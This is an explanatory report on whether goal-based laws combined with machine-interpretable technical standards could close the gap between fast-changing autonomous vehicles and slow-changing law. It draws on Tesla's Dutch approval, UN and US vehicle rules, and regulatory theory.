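# Goal-based regulation and machine-interpretable standards for autonomous systems

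## The proposal and the background it needs

Goal-based regulation is law that states the result a company must achieve and lets the company choose how to achieve it. The company must then show that it has done so. A machine-interpretable standard is a set of technical requirements encoded so that software can work out how they apply in a given case. One proposal for governing autonomous systems, such as self-driving vehicles, crewless ships and AI agents, combines the two. Legislators would write the goals into law, and expert committees would write the technical detail into machine-interpretable standards. The aim is to close the pacing gap, which arises when technology changes faster than legislators revise the law.

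Tesla's driver-assistance software is a current example of the mismatch. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved it for use in the Netherlands after testing it for more than a year and a half. It was approved under the name Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla has since changed to Tesla Assisted Driving. Parts of the system did not fit existing law. According to Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, existing rules deal with separate functions that work in parallel, whereas Tesla's software is "end-to-end", a single system that does the whole job. The RDW therefore relied on an exception in EU law, Article 39, which according to heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* lets member states approve technology for which no harmonised rules exist yet. If the European Commission authorises the approval for the whole EU, it must then adapt the ordinary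 rules to the new technology, which Traficom expects to take around two years.

Tesla kept changing its software in the meantime. Tessie's *Version 2026.2.9.7* (2026), a page on a third-party release tracker, dates version 14.3.1 to 14 April 2026, four days after the Dutch approval. The release notes list an upgraded stage in the training of the neural network and a rewritten compiler, with 20% faster reaction time as a result. Tessie dates version 14.3.3 to 17 May. At a release a month, Tesla would ship some two dozen versions in the time the Commission took to adapt the rules once. The RDW points out that European and American cars run different versions, so the tracker indicates how quickly Tesla develops its software but may not match what changed in Dutch cars.

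### Autonomous systems

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its actions in response to its surroundings without a human deciding each one. Tesla's software fits that description because it sets the car's speed and path, although the person behind the wheel is still legally the driver, watches the road, and must be ready to take over at once.

Researchers disagree about how much supervision the word "autonomous" allows. *A Path Dependent Approach for Characterizing the Legal Governance of Autonomous Systems* (Borson and Xu, 2022) requires adaptive decisions "independent of human interaction". *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) also starts from a strict definition, with no human supervision or control, but then grades systems by level of autonomy. Under partial autonomy, the system has full control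 while an operator monitors it, which is roughly Tesla's case. Under high autonomy, the operator may safely leave the system alone in some circumstances, for instance within a certain area. The paper distinguishes level from scope, which is how many kinds of decision the machine takes over. A vacuum cleaner that steers round the furniture has less scope than one that also picks a time when nobody is home, even if neither needs watching.

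The level of automation matters to a regulator because it determines who or what must manage the risk. Traficom describes the driver's monitoring and intervention as the primary means of managing risk in Tesla's system. Without a driver, safety depends entirely on the machine and its maker.

Driverless vehicles change quickly too. Waymo (2023), which runs driverless taxis, wrote that a single update can sometimes resolve a problem from a couple of weeks earlier, and gave the example of heavy fog that had temporarily caused trouble for its cars in one San Francisco neighbourhood. That is the company's own account, but the law moves much more slowly. The United Nations' global technical regulation for automated driving took roughly ten years to finalise, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley. A UN forum adopted the first global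 rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, as The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports. However, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) notes that early predictions of widespread automated driving had failed to come true, so lawmakers had little to regulate for part of that decade.

### Who writes the rules, and who can change them

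Borson and Xu argue that a separate body of "autonomy law" is unlikely to govern autonomous systems. Self-driving cars enter a field that already has car law, and diagnostic programs enter one that already has medical-device law, so the new rules will grow out of the old ones. They predict this from a comparison of aviation, motor vehicles and medical devices, and do not claim to have proved it. If they are right, anyone who wants to change how the law treats autonomous systems has to start from the existing layers of law, all of which are present in European vehicle law.

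The top layer is the statute, which only a legislature can change. For cars in the EU it is Regulation 2018/858, which sets out how vehicles gain approval for the market. Despite its name, it is in effect a statute, because the European Parliament and the Council adopted it together. Changing it requires both institutions to agree, which normally takes years. Borson and Xu describe a trade-off in which legislatures answer to voters but have limited technical competence, while the reverse is true of government agencies.

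Detailed regulations come next. Many of those for cars are UN regulations, which governments negotiate in Geneva. Regulation 2018/858 brings these into EU law, either as requirements or as alternatives to the EU's own rules (EUR-Lex). UN Regulation 171, on driver-assistance systems like Tesla's, shows how long the process can take. The UN sent the draft to governments on 22 March 2024, giving them six months to opt out. None did, and the regulation entered into force on 22 September 2024 (United Nations, 2024). An amendment then extended it to systems that start manoeuvres themselves or skip the request to put hands on the wheel. The amendment was formally proposed on 17 December 2024, according to *UN R171* (2024), an entry in GlobalAutoRegs' database of vehicle rules, and became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). That took about nine months, including a fixed six-month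 waiting period but not the earlier drafting. A regulation can therefore change within a year when governments agree on a limited amendment, but creating one from nothing can take a decade.

Regulators such as the RDW apply these texts. The RDW cannot rewrite Regulation 171, but it can decide whether a product complies and how closely to monitor it afterwards, and it can revise those decisions within months. For Tesla's system, it raised the frequency of mandatory safety reports from yearly to monthly, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. The system initially let drivers choose a margin of up to 50% above the detected speed limit. In November 2026, less than seven months after the approval, the RDW accepted Tesla's request to cut that margin to 10%, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). The committee of EU member states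 was slower. In June, Traficom expected the committee to vote in October, but by December the *Q&A* (2026) from ETSC, a road-safety organisation, gave 15 December as a possible date.

Regulators can also publish guidance. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes one useful kind, the "acceptable means of compliance", which is a non-binding procedure that a manufacturer may follow to show that it meets the regulations. A manufacturer that uses another method must show an equivalent level of safety, and if the authority agrees, it may add that method to the guidance.

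Technical standards come from a different set of institutions, such as ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. Committees of experts write the standards by consensus, which requires the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues but not unanimity. Companies usually follow a standard by choice, unless a law or a regulator gives it some legal effect. Fisher and colleagues counted nearly 900 ISO standards for the automotive sector alone, and remarked that regulators never use many of the standards that exist. Borson and Xu consider standards often more flexible than binding rules, because committees face fewer procedural hurdles. A standard can be faster to produce than a statute, but committees of competitors can still take a long time to agree.

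The last piece of background is conformity assessment, which means checking that a product meets its requirements. Either the maker or an outside body can do it. In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars, and the authority checks them once they are on the road. In the EU, an authority must grant "type approval" before a car reaches the market. The RDW issues about 50,000 such approvals a year, for whole vehicles and for components. For Tesla's system, it checked how the company had collected and analysed its data, compared cars with and without the software, and carried out more than 1,000 of its own test runs. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026) puts the number of individual compliance requirements at more than 400. The authority must also decide how much of this work to repeat for a new version of the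 software, so conformity assessment takes time that revising the rules does not reduce.

### Two meanings of "standard"

Lawyers and engineers use the word "standard" for nearly opposite things. Engineers mean a document from a body like ISO, usually long, detailed and full of measurements. Legal theorists mean a requirement in general words, such as "reasonable care", whose content a court or regulator settles when applying it to a case. They contrast this with a "rule", whose content the lawmaker fixes in advance. Two examples that Smith (2022) borrows from the British government in *Inside the Pyramid* show the difference. "Do not exceed 70mph" is a rule, and "drive prudently" is what a legal theorist would call a standard.

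Within two pages, Borson and Xu use "standard" for ISO documents, for the duty of reasonable care in negligence law, and for binding government requirements such as the shape of the icon on a defroster button. The ambiguity matters here because the proposal involves both the lawyer's and the engineer's senses of the word. It would make the law more general, and so more like a standard as lawyers use the term, and it would move the detail into standards as engineers use it. Those documents set fixed thresholds, so they look much more like what lawyers call "rules". In this report, "technical standard", or "standard" for short, means only the engineer's document, and "open norm" means the lawyer's general requirement.

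### The argument in five premises

The legal half of the proposal is not new and did not start with autonomous systems. For *Proportionate and adaptive governance of innovative technologies*, Tait and Banda interviewed people who work on cell therapies, synthetic biology and financial technology. The interviewees generally favoured binding regulations written in very general terms, with the procedures and specifications set out in guidelines and standards. BSI, the British standards body, published the report and has an obvious interest in that answer, but the idea deserves to be considered on its merits. The other half, putting the standards into a form that software can interpret, comes from standards bodies and computer scientists. ISO and IEC have a joint programme for this called SMART.

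Put together, the argument runs as follows, with the main reason for believing each premise.

1. *Autonomous systems change faster than legislators revise the law, and the mismatch does harm.* Rules that nobody wrote with a new system in mind can keep a safe product off the road for years, or let a dangerous one through because no requirement covers the danger.
2. *The mismatch comes mainly from technical detail in the law, while the goals behind the detail stay valid.* By June 2026 expert groups had submitted 92 amendment proposals across 88 UN regulations to make them fit automated vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems*, and it is easy to believe that the aim of a safe vehicle needed no amendment at all.
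3. *Assessors can judge reliably whether a system meets a goal.* Where no list of pass-or-fail tests could cover everything a complex system might do, Smith observes, industries already use a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and the UN's new framework for automated driving does the same.
4. *Standards bodies can revise the detail faster than legislators can, without loss of legitimacy.* A committee can amend its own document without waiting for a parliament, and the consensus procedure gives the affected parties a say.
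5. *Standards bodies can encode standards so that machines interpret them correctly and revisions reach systems at once.* A car that already downloads new driving software could download a new requirement in the same way.

Conclusion: goals in law, together with machine-interpretable standards, close the pacing gap.

The conclusion as it stands needs all five premises, but some failures would do more harm than others. If assessors cannot judge goals reliably (premise 3), a company could declare that it had met the goal and no one could contradict it, which is worse than an outdated rule that an inspector can at least check. If the goals themselves go out of date (premise 2), because people have not settled how safe a driverless car should be or whose safety comes first, moving the detail out of legislation would still leave the hardest question with the legislature, on its timetable. And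 if standards committees turn out to be slow, or are dominated by the companies with the most staff to send (premise 4), the same gap would reappear in the standards, with less public scrutiny.

Premise 5 is the most technically ambitious. In 2020 Fisher and colleagues wrote that it was not possible to turn written standards into formal specifications, which tools could use to check a system's behaviour. But if this premise failed, it would do the least harm to the rest of the proposal. Legislators could still state goals, and committees could still write standards for engineers to read. A revised standard would then reach the vehicle only after the manufacturer's engineers had interpreted it, changed the software and, where the law requires it, obtained approval for the change.

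## Whether law falls behind technology, and when that matters

Lawyers complained that the law could not keep up with machines long before anyone built an autonomous system. By 1858 there were two treatises on the legal problems of railways. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, found the same image of law losing a race with technology in writing on railways, in vitro fertilisation, computers and the internet. The usual name for this gap, the "pacing problem", is much newer. Carp (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, credits it to the law professor Gary Marchant, who used it in a 2011 book he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. Carp also quotes a 1986 statement by the Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory body to the US Congress, that technological change was "now outpacing the legal structure".

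Legislating earlier often fails because of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described in 1980. While a technology is new, nobody knows enough about its effects to regulate it well. Once the effects are clear, people and companies depend on the technology so heavily that changing it is expensive. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) discusses this dilemma alongside the pacing problem.

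The US safety standard for electric vehicles illustrates the early half of the dilemma. NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety agency, started work in 1991, proposed a standard in 1998 and issued it in 2010, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022). The centre points out that a standard of this kind needs a fairly mature technology whose performance a laboratory can measure. NHTSA probably spent some of those nineteen years finding out what to require.

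### Four kinds of mismatch

The image of a race suggests a single problem, but Bennett Moses distinguishes four, and vehicle law has examples of them all.

Sometimes no rule covers the new conduct. US federal standards regulate a car's brakes and bumpers, but none tests how well software drives. NHTSA says it will look for suitable tests, but it has not proposed a rule, and Sidley doubts in *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) that one will be final under the current administration. Companies would welcome some of the missing rules. In October 2026, NHTSA proposed allowing blue-green lights that could signal that a vehicle is driving itself, as Garner-Bunch (2026) reports in *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal*.

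In other cases a rule exists, but lawyers cannot tell how it applies. Before in vitro fertilisation, the woman who bore a child was always its genetic mother, so "mother" in a law meant one person, adoption aside. Afterwards it could mean either of two women. "Driver" is becoming ambiguous in a similar way. If a law requires "the driver" to stop after a collision and nobody is at the controls, the duty might fall on a passenger, a remote supervisor or the company that runs the software. Bennett Moses argues that careful drafting cannot prevent this sort of uncertainty, because no lawmaker in 1800 could have foreseen that "mother" would need a definition.

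A rule can also apply clearly and still cover too much or too little for its purpose. US crash-protection standards require sun visors, which a car without a human driver may not need. The rear visibility standard covers too little. It uses test objects to check mirrors and backup cameras, which serve a human driver. NHTSA has to add a requirement before it can check whether a driverless car detects the same objects.

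Finally, a rule becomes obsolete when the reason for it has gone. Bennett Moses imagines a ban on vehicles in a park, meant to keep the park quiet. If a few vehicles become silent, the ban is too broad, and if they all do, it is pointless. The US requirement for a brake pedal falls between these cases because it is obsolete for cars that nobody can drive by hand but as useful as ever for other cars. The Department of Transportation proposed in 2026 to drop the requirement for cars with higher levels of automation, as Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports.

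### Ten years of cameras and mirrors

The American rule on mirrors shows how long a badly fitting rule can last, even when an expert agency can change it without going to Congress. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 111 requires mirrors that show drivers what is beside and behind them. Cars with cameras and a screen in place of side mirrors have been available in Europe since 2016, but the GW Regulatory Studies Center noted in 2022 that they were still not available in the United States.

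In October 2019, in response to two petitions, NHTSA asked the public whether it should permit cameras instead of mirrors. It did so through an "advance notice", which an agency uses to gather information before deciding whether to propose anything. One petitioner, the truck maker DTNA, argued that cameras widen the field of view, eliminate blind spots and are at least as safe as mirrors, according to Heavy Duty Trucking (2019). NHTSA objected that both petitions gave fuel economy as the main benefit and that neither contained objective safety data, as FreightWaves' *Trump administration to consider mirrorless trucks* reports.

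Nearly six years later, NHTSA (2025) was still studying how drivers use cameras compared with mirrors, and said it needed the results to decide what to do about the 2019 notice. An earlier request for comments on the study had drawn no replies. The agenda that the Department of Transportation published in July 2026 includes a revision of Standard 111, but Sidley describes the revision as being for vehicles without human drivers. Trucking companies have had to rely on a separate regulator, the FMCSA, which had already granted one camera maker a five-year exemption by the time of the 2019 notice. In November 2026 the FMCSA was again asking whether fleets should be allowed to replace mirrors with cameras (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *FMCSA seeks input on using cameras in place of truck mirrors*).

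A differently worded rule would have saved some of this time. If Standard 111 had required a clear view to the side and rear by any means, a carmaker could have fitted cameras as soon as it had evidence that they provided that view. Someone would still have had to answer NHTSA's question of whether people drive as safely with a screen as with a mirror. Under the new wording, that would have been the manufacturer instead of the agency, and because American carmakers certify their own cars, the manufacturer could have relied on its own answer. Whether that would have been an improvement depends on how good the evidence was, and in 2019 the petitioners had not supplied any.

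The harm done by the delay is also hard to estimate. The petitioners mainly wanted to save fuel, and without safety data nobody can say whether the wait led to more deaths or fewer. Meanwhile, blind-spot alerts and lane-keeping assistance became popular in new cars, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center explains that these did not replace anything older. A rule that prescribes a device holds back an invention only if the invention would replace that device.

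### Regulations written for a human driver

Much of vehicle law takes a human driver for granted, but self-driving cars replace that driver. NHTSA's July agenda lists eight rulemakings to adapt ten federal standards to automated vehicles. One of these standards, on stability control, "assumes the presence of a human driver using a steering wheel". Sidley calls the changes "surgical" because they adjust existing requirements without adding any for the driving itself.

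The United Nations has a larger version of the same task, which produced the 92 amendment proposals mentioned earlier. According to session reports on GlobalAutoRegs, the French representative, speaking for the chairs of the expert groups, warned of possible delays in November 2025 and suggested spreading the amendments over two sessions in 2026. The UN forum still aimed to adopt them all in June, together with its new rules for automated driving. The European Commission's representative wanted the work finished by then even if individual countries had to submit proposals themselves. A few weeks later, in a four-day session, the working party on passive safety adopted 18 amendments to regulations including those on seat belts, frontal collisions and pedestrian protection.

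Eighteen amendments in four days is fast, even though a task force had prepared them. Once governments wanted driverless cars to fit the rules, committees could make small corrections in bulk. The outdated assumptions had done little damage before then, because hardly anyone had a driverless car to submit for approval. The age of a rule is therefore a poor measure of the pacing gap, which does little harm until there are products that the rule obstructs or fails to cover.

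### The case for leaving the law alone

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that legislators should usually not try to close the gap between law and new technology. He says the law already has general rules on negligence, defective products and fraud that apply whatever tool a person uses, and that courts fit new facts into these rules case by case.

Elevators are one of his main examples. Elisha Otis demonstrated his safety brake in 1854, and as elevators spread, courts dealt with accidents much as they dealt with other negligence cases, by asking whether the person responsible had taken reasonable care. Legislatures then added detailed rules, some of which now look silly. Many states made it illegal for anyone under eighteen to operate an elevator that travelled faster than 200 feet per minute (a little over two miles an hour).

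Dickinson thinks courts can handle self-driving cars in the same way. A manufacturer is liable for a flawed design, and a human supervisor for carelessness. He admits some cases are harder, such as when a car swerves to avoid an obstacle that was never there and nobody can trace the error to a particular decision. But when proof is missing, courts can hold a manufacturer liable without fault, or presume carelessness if the accident is of a kind that carelessness normally causes. In 2013 a federal court let claims over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars proceed even though the plaintiffs' expert could not identify the software bug.

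He also sees delay as a protection against bad laws. To regulate self-driving cars well, lawmakers would need to know what the sensors can do and how much risk people in each community will accept for convenience. No central body can collect the second kind of knowledge. Lawmakers who lack expertise ask the industry for it, and large companies recommend rules that they can meet more easily than their competitors can. Once a rule is in force, agencies avoid changing it because the procedure is so burdensome.

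Dickinson's main case study is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to catch hackers and extended in 1996 to practically every computer with an internet connection. The Act prohibits "exceeding authorized access". On a broad reading, employees who checked their private email against company policy were breaking federal law, and the Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021. The example is a good reason for caution about legislating for new technology, but it also shows that general wording can cause problems as technology changes, because the trouble came from a vague phrase and not from excessive technical detail.

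Bennett Moses's history of the railways fits Dickinson's argument less well. In the 1840s American courts decided that railway workers accepted the risks of their job and could not sue their employers for many injuries. One reason was that the workers were supposedly in the best position to prevent accidents. Then inventors developed power brakes and automatic couplers, which only the companies could install. The companies had little incentive to do so while the old doctrine protected them, and in 1890 just 17% of new freight cars had train brakes. Three years later Congress required the equipment and took the defence away from companies that did not use it. The general law had failed to adapt for decades, many workers had died as a result, and the remedy was a prescriptive rule.

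General law also doesn't help a company when a specific rule stands in its way. A court applying negligence law cannot excuse a carmaker from a rule that requires mirrors. Dickinson's argument is much stronger where no specific rule exists. In those cases, the US recall system adds a further safeguard by requiring manufacturers to recall vehicles with dangerous flaws even if nobody has been hurt. The GW Regulatory Studies Center argues that this general duty, combined with detailed standards for mature technology, already gives the country a flexible system.

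Other sceptics question whether law lags behind technology, or why it does. Fairfield, in *Runaway Technology*, argues that law can keep up and is often far ahead. Thierer, in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, accepts that there is a gap but attributes much of it to Congress, which has too few staff, gives technology bills low priority and tends to pass hard questions to agencies that it can blame later. He cites a 2017 Deloitte survey, which found that 68% of federal regulations had never been updated and another 17% only once. Some of those regulations may not have needed updating, but if neglect is the main cause of the gap, technical standards could become outdated too.

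### What a change of drafting could cure

Bennett Moses tests the idea of "technology-neutral" drafting on an imaginary law about brakes. The narrowest version requires every vehicle to have anti-lock brakes. A broader version requires every vehicle to stop within a certain distance on a wet road, which is fair to all existing types of brake. But this version would exclude a car with weaker brakes and a radar that warned of hazards much earlier, even if that car were just as safe. She therefore broadens the law again to require vehicles to avoid harmful collisions with an object that becomes visible at a given distance. The broadest version requires everyone to act so as to preserve human life. No invention could make that obsolete, but it would have little effect on how anyone designs a car. She advises stating the most general goal that still works in practice.

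She thought that only science fiction, such as flying cars or teleportation, could defeat the rule about collisions. But her wording of the rule refers to an object that "becomes visible to a driver", and nineteen years later it does not fit driverless cars. She set out to make the rule neutral and still built in an assumption that she had no reason to notice. People who draft goal-based laws will do the same.

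US copyright law has tried both technology-neutral and technology-specific drafting. Congress tried to make the Copyright Act of 1976 technology-neutral, but Dickinson says briefly that home video recorders and digital streaming led to disputes lawmakers had not foreseen. He relies on a 2016 article by Brad Greenberg, who argued that the Act aged quickly despite its neutral wording. Congress designed the much more specific Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 around digital tapes, and Bennett Moses notes that it failed to compensate copyright owners for the vast amount of copying that moved to the internet. Neither approach held up well, but people could still argue about how the neutral law applied to a new device, while the specific law no longer covered most of the copying it was meant to deal with.

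Goal-based drafting is therefore most useful where a rule covers too much or too little because it names a device, as Standard 111 does. It can also delay a rule's obsolescence. In 1927 the only way to stop radio stations from interfering with each other was to give each its own frequency. Later technology let stations share frequencies, which undermined the rule of separate frequencies but not the aim of preventing interference.

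General wording helps less with conduct that no rule covers. A broad duty to build safe vehicles gives a regulator grounds to act against a dangerous driverless car, but someone still has to decide how safe such a car must be. General wording may well increase uncertainty, because it leaves more for a regulator or court to decide when applying it.

Bennett Moses's answer is for legislatures to set fairly broad goals and let expert agencies supply the detail and resolve doubts. In the United States she counted on the Chevron doctrine, under which courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court overruled Chevron in 2024, so American agencies can no longer settle such questions with the same authority. They can still write detailed rules where Congress has told them to, but that power alone does not keep rules up to date, as NHTSA has had it over mirrors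 all along.

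## What goal-based regulation is, and how it differs from other kinds

Britain has regulated workplace safety through broad goals for half a century, making it a long trial of the approach that Bennett Moses recommends. In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens reviewed the existing law, made up of nine main groups of statutes with around 500 sets of regulations beneath them. Robens thought the most basic fault was that there was "too much law". According to Decker's *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* (2018), the committee concluded that the people who create risks, and those who work with them, should be mainly responsible for safety, and that more regulations and inspectors could not take their place.

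Parliament adopted this approach in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. The Act gives employers general duties, and qualifies many of them with the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable". An employer must weigh each risk against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it, and may reject a measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The phrase is useful for dealing with new technology because what employers must do can change without an amendment. For example, an employer may be able to justify doing without a sensor that stops a machine when a worker comes too close if it costs £50,000, but would probably have to install it if the price fell to £500.

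Employers still need to know what to do in practice, so the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act, publishes voluntary guidance and a smaller number of Approved Codes of Practice (53 in 2011). If the HSE prosecutes an employer who did not follow a relevant code, the court can find the employer at fault unless they show that they complied with the law in some other way. The HSE also keeps some prescriptive rules, for instance where a hazard is obvious and serious, or where fair competition requires every company to take the same measures.

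### Five ways to require a safe distance

Regulators and academics use many names for alternatives to prescriptive rules, often inconsistently. The law professor Cary Coglianese sorts rules by two distinctions, which the National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* also adopts. The first is whether a rule requires a means, such as fitting a device, or an end, which is a result to achieve. The second is whether the rule targets one step on the way to an accident or the whole problem.

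A prescriptive rule requires a particular means for one step, as the American mirror requirement does. A performance-based rule sets a measurable outcome for one step, such as a limit on emissions from a chimney. Management-based regulation also requires a means, but for the whole problem, by making a company analyse its own risks, plan how to control them and carry out the plan. A general duty to avoid harm sets the outcome for the whole problem and is usually enforced through penalties after an accident.

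Goal-based regulation sets a broad goal and requires the company to show, normally in advance, that its product achieves it. The company therefore has to do much of the same analysis as under management-based regulation. But a company with a sound plan has complied with a management-based rule even if its product later turns out to be unsafe, whereas under a goal-based rule the plan is only evidence that the product is safe.

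Principles-based regulation is even vaguer. The law firm Gowling WLG describes it as using the language of values, such as integrity or fairness, and focusing less on measurable results. Decker treats principles-based and performance-based regulation as types of goal-based regulation because they all leave companies more choice than precise rules do. This grouping is reasonable for comparing flexible law with rigid law, but it hides differences that matter to an engineer. The table uses invented wording to show how a legislator might require a self-driving car to keep a safe distance under each approach.

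| Kind of regulation | Possible requirement | What an inspector would check |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | The car must have a radar of an approved type that applies the brakes if the gap falls below 50 metres. | The radar and the braking distance |
| Performance-based | The car must stay at least two seconds behind the vehicle ahead. | The measured gap |
| Management-based | The maker must identify when the car might follow too closely, plan how to prevent it, and keep the plan up to date. | The plan and whether the maker follows it |
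| Goal-based | The car must keep far enough back to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead, and the maker must show that it does. | The maker's argument and evidence |
| Principles-based | The maker must design the car to show consideration for other road users. | The maker's choices as a whole |

A car travelling at 90 km/h covers 50 metres in two seconds. At 30 km/h it takes six seconds, so the prescriptive version would leave needlessly long gaps in city traffic. At 130 km/h it takes less than a second and a half, so the gap would be too short. The performance-based version solves this problem and also lets the maker use cameras instead of radar. But two seconds is a rule of thumb for human drivers, who are slow to react. A machine that reacts faster might safely leave a smaller gap, and any car needs a larger one on ice.

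The goal-based version can accommodate all these cases because it contains no number. But since it doesn't specify how suddenly the maker should assume the vehicle ahead might stop, somebody still has to choose that number. A truck that brakes normally takes some distance to come to rest, while one that hits a bridge stops almost at once. A car that always left enough room for the second case would keep so far back that other drivers would constantly cut in.

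Companies and regulators can easily mistake one kind of regulation for another. UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, requires a carmaker to run a system for managing security risks and to apply it to each type of vehicle. In *Goal-Based Regulation*, an essay for the consultancy NCC Group, James (2025) calls this goal-based regulation in action, but in Coglianese's terms it is closer to management-based regulation. James explains that the authority does not assume testers will find no weaknesses, and wants to know whether the carmaker has a working process for dealing with them. James contrasts this with rules on vehicle emissions, which are performance-based and depend on repeatable measurements and on preventing manufacturers from cheating.

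In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer studied cases in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, and found that requiring companies to follow a process can work when the companies differ from one another and regulators have trouble monitoring the results. Driverless cars seem to meet both conditions. Manufacturers use different combinations of sensors and software, and serious crashes are so rare per mile that a regulator would need data from a great deal of driving to measure how often a new system causes them. Regulators therefore have good reason to examine a company's safety process as well as its product, and a legislator who sets a goal for driverless cars cannot expect an inspector simply to measure whether a company has met it.

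### Montana's speed limit without a number

A police officer can enforce "do not exceed 70mph" with a speed gun, but has to use judgement to enforce "drive prudently". The contrast between these two rules comes from Decker, an Oxford academic, although Smith attributes it to the British government. The government's business department published Decker's paper, but Decker makes clear that the views in it are not the department's.

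In 1995, the US state of Montana replaced its numerical daytime speed limit for cars with a "basic rule" that drivers must be reasonable and prudent. According to Decker's summary, King and Sunstein found that the change had little short-term effect on how fast or how safely Montanans drove, perhaps because informal norms already governed their behaviour. But tourists drove faster, and some drove recklessly. Drivers and police officers interpreted the rule in many different ways, so they argued more at the roadside, and contested cases piled up in the courts.

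In December 1998 the Montana Supreme Court (1998) reversed the conviction of a driver, Rudy Stanko, under the basic rule. The court held by four votes to three that the rule was so vague that it violated the state constitution's guarantee of due process, because it did not give drivers fair notice of what speed would break the law, as Trucknews' *Montana looks for a quick solution on speed limits* reports. Legislators then restored numerical limits but kept the open norm. The Montana Legislature's *61-8-303. Speed restrictions*, a later version of the law, sets maximum speeds and also requires drivers to go slower when conditions make that prudent.

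A European carmaker would have less reason than Stanko to complain that it lacked fair notice, because it learns during type approval whether the authority accepts its interpretation. An American carmaker may learn only afterwards that the regulator disagrees. The behaviour of Montana's residents and tourists suggests that an open norm works better among people who already share an understanding of what it requires. Makers of driverless cars have had little time to develop that understanding.

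### The cost of deciding in advance

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the cost of deciding what the law requires before people act with the cost of deciding it afterwards. Rules usually cost more to create, because lawmakers must work out their content in advance. Open norms cost more to use, because each person has to work out what the norm requires, and a court may have to do it again.

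Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule costs 100 to write and 1 to apply in each case, while an open norm costs 20 to write and 3 to apply. After *n* cases, the rule has cost 100 + *n* and the open norm 20 + 3*n*, so the totals are equal at 40 cases. If new technology makes the rule obsolete after 10 cases, the rule has cost 110, while the open norm would have cost 50. If the rule stays in use for 100 cases, it has cost 200, while the open norm would have cost 320.

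In this model, the choice depends on how many cases arise before the technology changes, not on how many years pass. Millions of people have to obey a speed limit every day, so the limit could be worth writing even if it lasted only a year. Authorities approve very few fundamentally new driving systems, and each raises different questions, so an open norm is more likely to be cheaper for regulating these systems.

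The model leaves out several factors. Decker points out that it assumes a lawmaker and a court would eventually settle on the same content for the law, so it does not count the damage an outdated rule does by blocking a good product or allowing a dangerous one. Counting this damage would favour open norms. In favour of exact rules, Kaplow notes that people are more likely to act as the law intends if they can find out cheaply what it requires. Companies also know their own costs better than regulators do, so they can exaggerate how difficult a safety measure would be. And penalties after the event deter a company less if the harm it might cause exceeds everything it owns. Decker reports that some scholars therefore favour exact rules, set in advance, for risks such as fires, contaminated food and the transport of dangerous materials.

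A regulator can change methods over time, for example by starting with an open norm and publishing guidance after 10 cases. Suppose the guidance costs 30, much less than writing the rule at the start, because the regulator has already seen the main problems in those cases. If the guidance reduces the cost of each later case from 3 to 1, the total after 100 cases is 170, which is less than for either the rule or the open norm alone. The guidance recovers its cost if it stays in use for 15 further cases. Regulators thus have a good economic reason to write detailed guidance even when the law states only a goal.

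### The five tiers used in shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has a formal scheme for connecting goals to technical detail. Its goal-based standards have five tiers:

1. **Goals** state what a ship must achieve, for instance that it remains safe throughout its working life.
2. **Functional requirements** state what the ship must be able to do to meet the goals, such as withstand the waves it is likely to encounter.
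3. **Verification** is a check that the detailed rules satisfy the goals and functional requirements.
4. **Detailed rules** contain the specific requirements, such as how thick the steel of the hull must be.
5. **Industry standards** cover the methods and practices that shipbuilders use in their everyday work.

Classification societies, private bodies that set technical requirements for ships and inspect them, write many of the detailed rules. James explains that, for ship construction, the IMO requires these societies to show that their rules meet its goals. This check covers the societies' rules, and individual ships are still inspected. A shipyard can still work from exact measurements, even though the law above them is goal-based. The IMO's code for autonomous ships also begins with functional goals.

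In the self-driving car example, the goal would be to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead. The functional requirement would be to detect when that vehicle brakes and slow down in time. The two-second gap would be a detailed rule, and a method for testing the sensors would be an industry standard. If machines reacted quickly enough to need less than two seconds, a committee could change the detailed rule without asking a legislature to change the goal. Someone would still have to verify that the new rule satisfied the goal, which could take longer than changing the rule.

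### Whether the goals stay valid

The safe-distance example supports premise 2 of the proposal, that technical detail goes out of date while the goals behind it remain valid. People will want cars to avoid collisions whatever technology the cars use. But no car can avoid every collision, so a usable goal must also include an acceptable level of risk. The usual approach is to compare the car with a human driver. The British government has proposed the safety of "careful and competent human drivers" as the main benchmark for self-driving vehicles.

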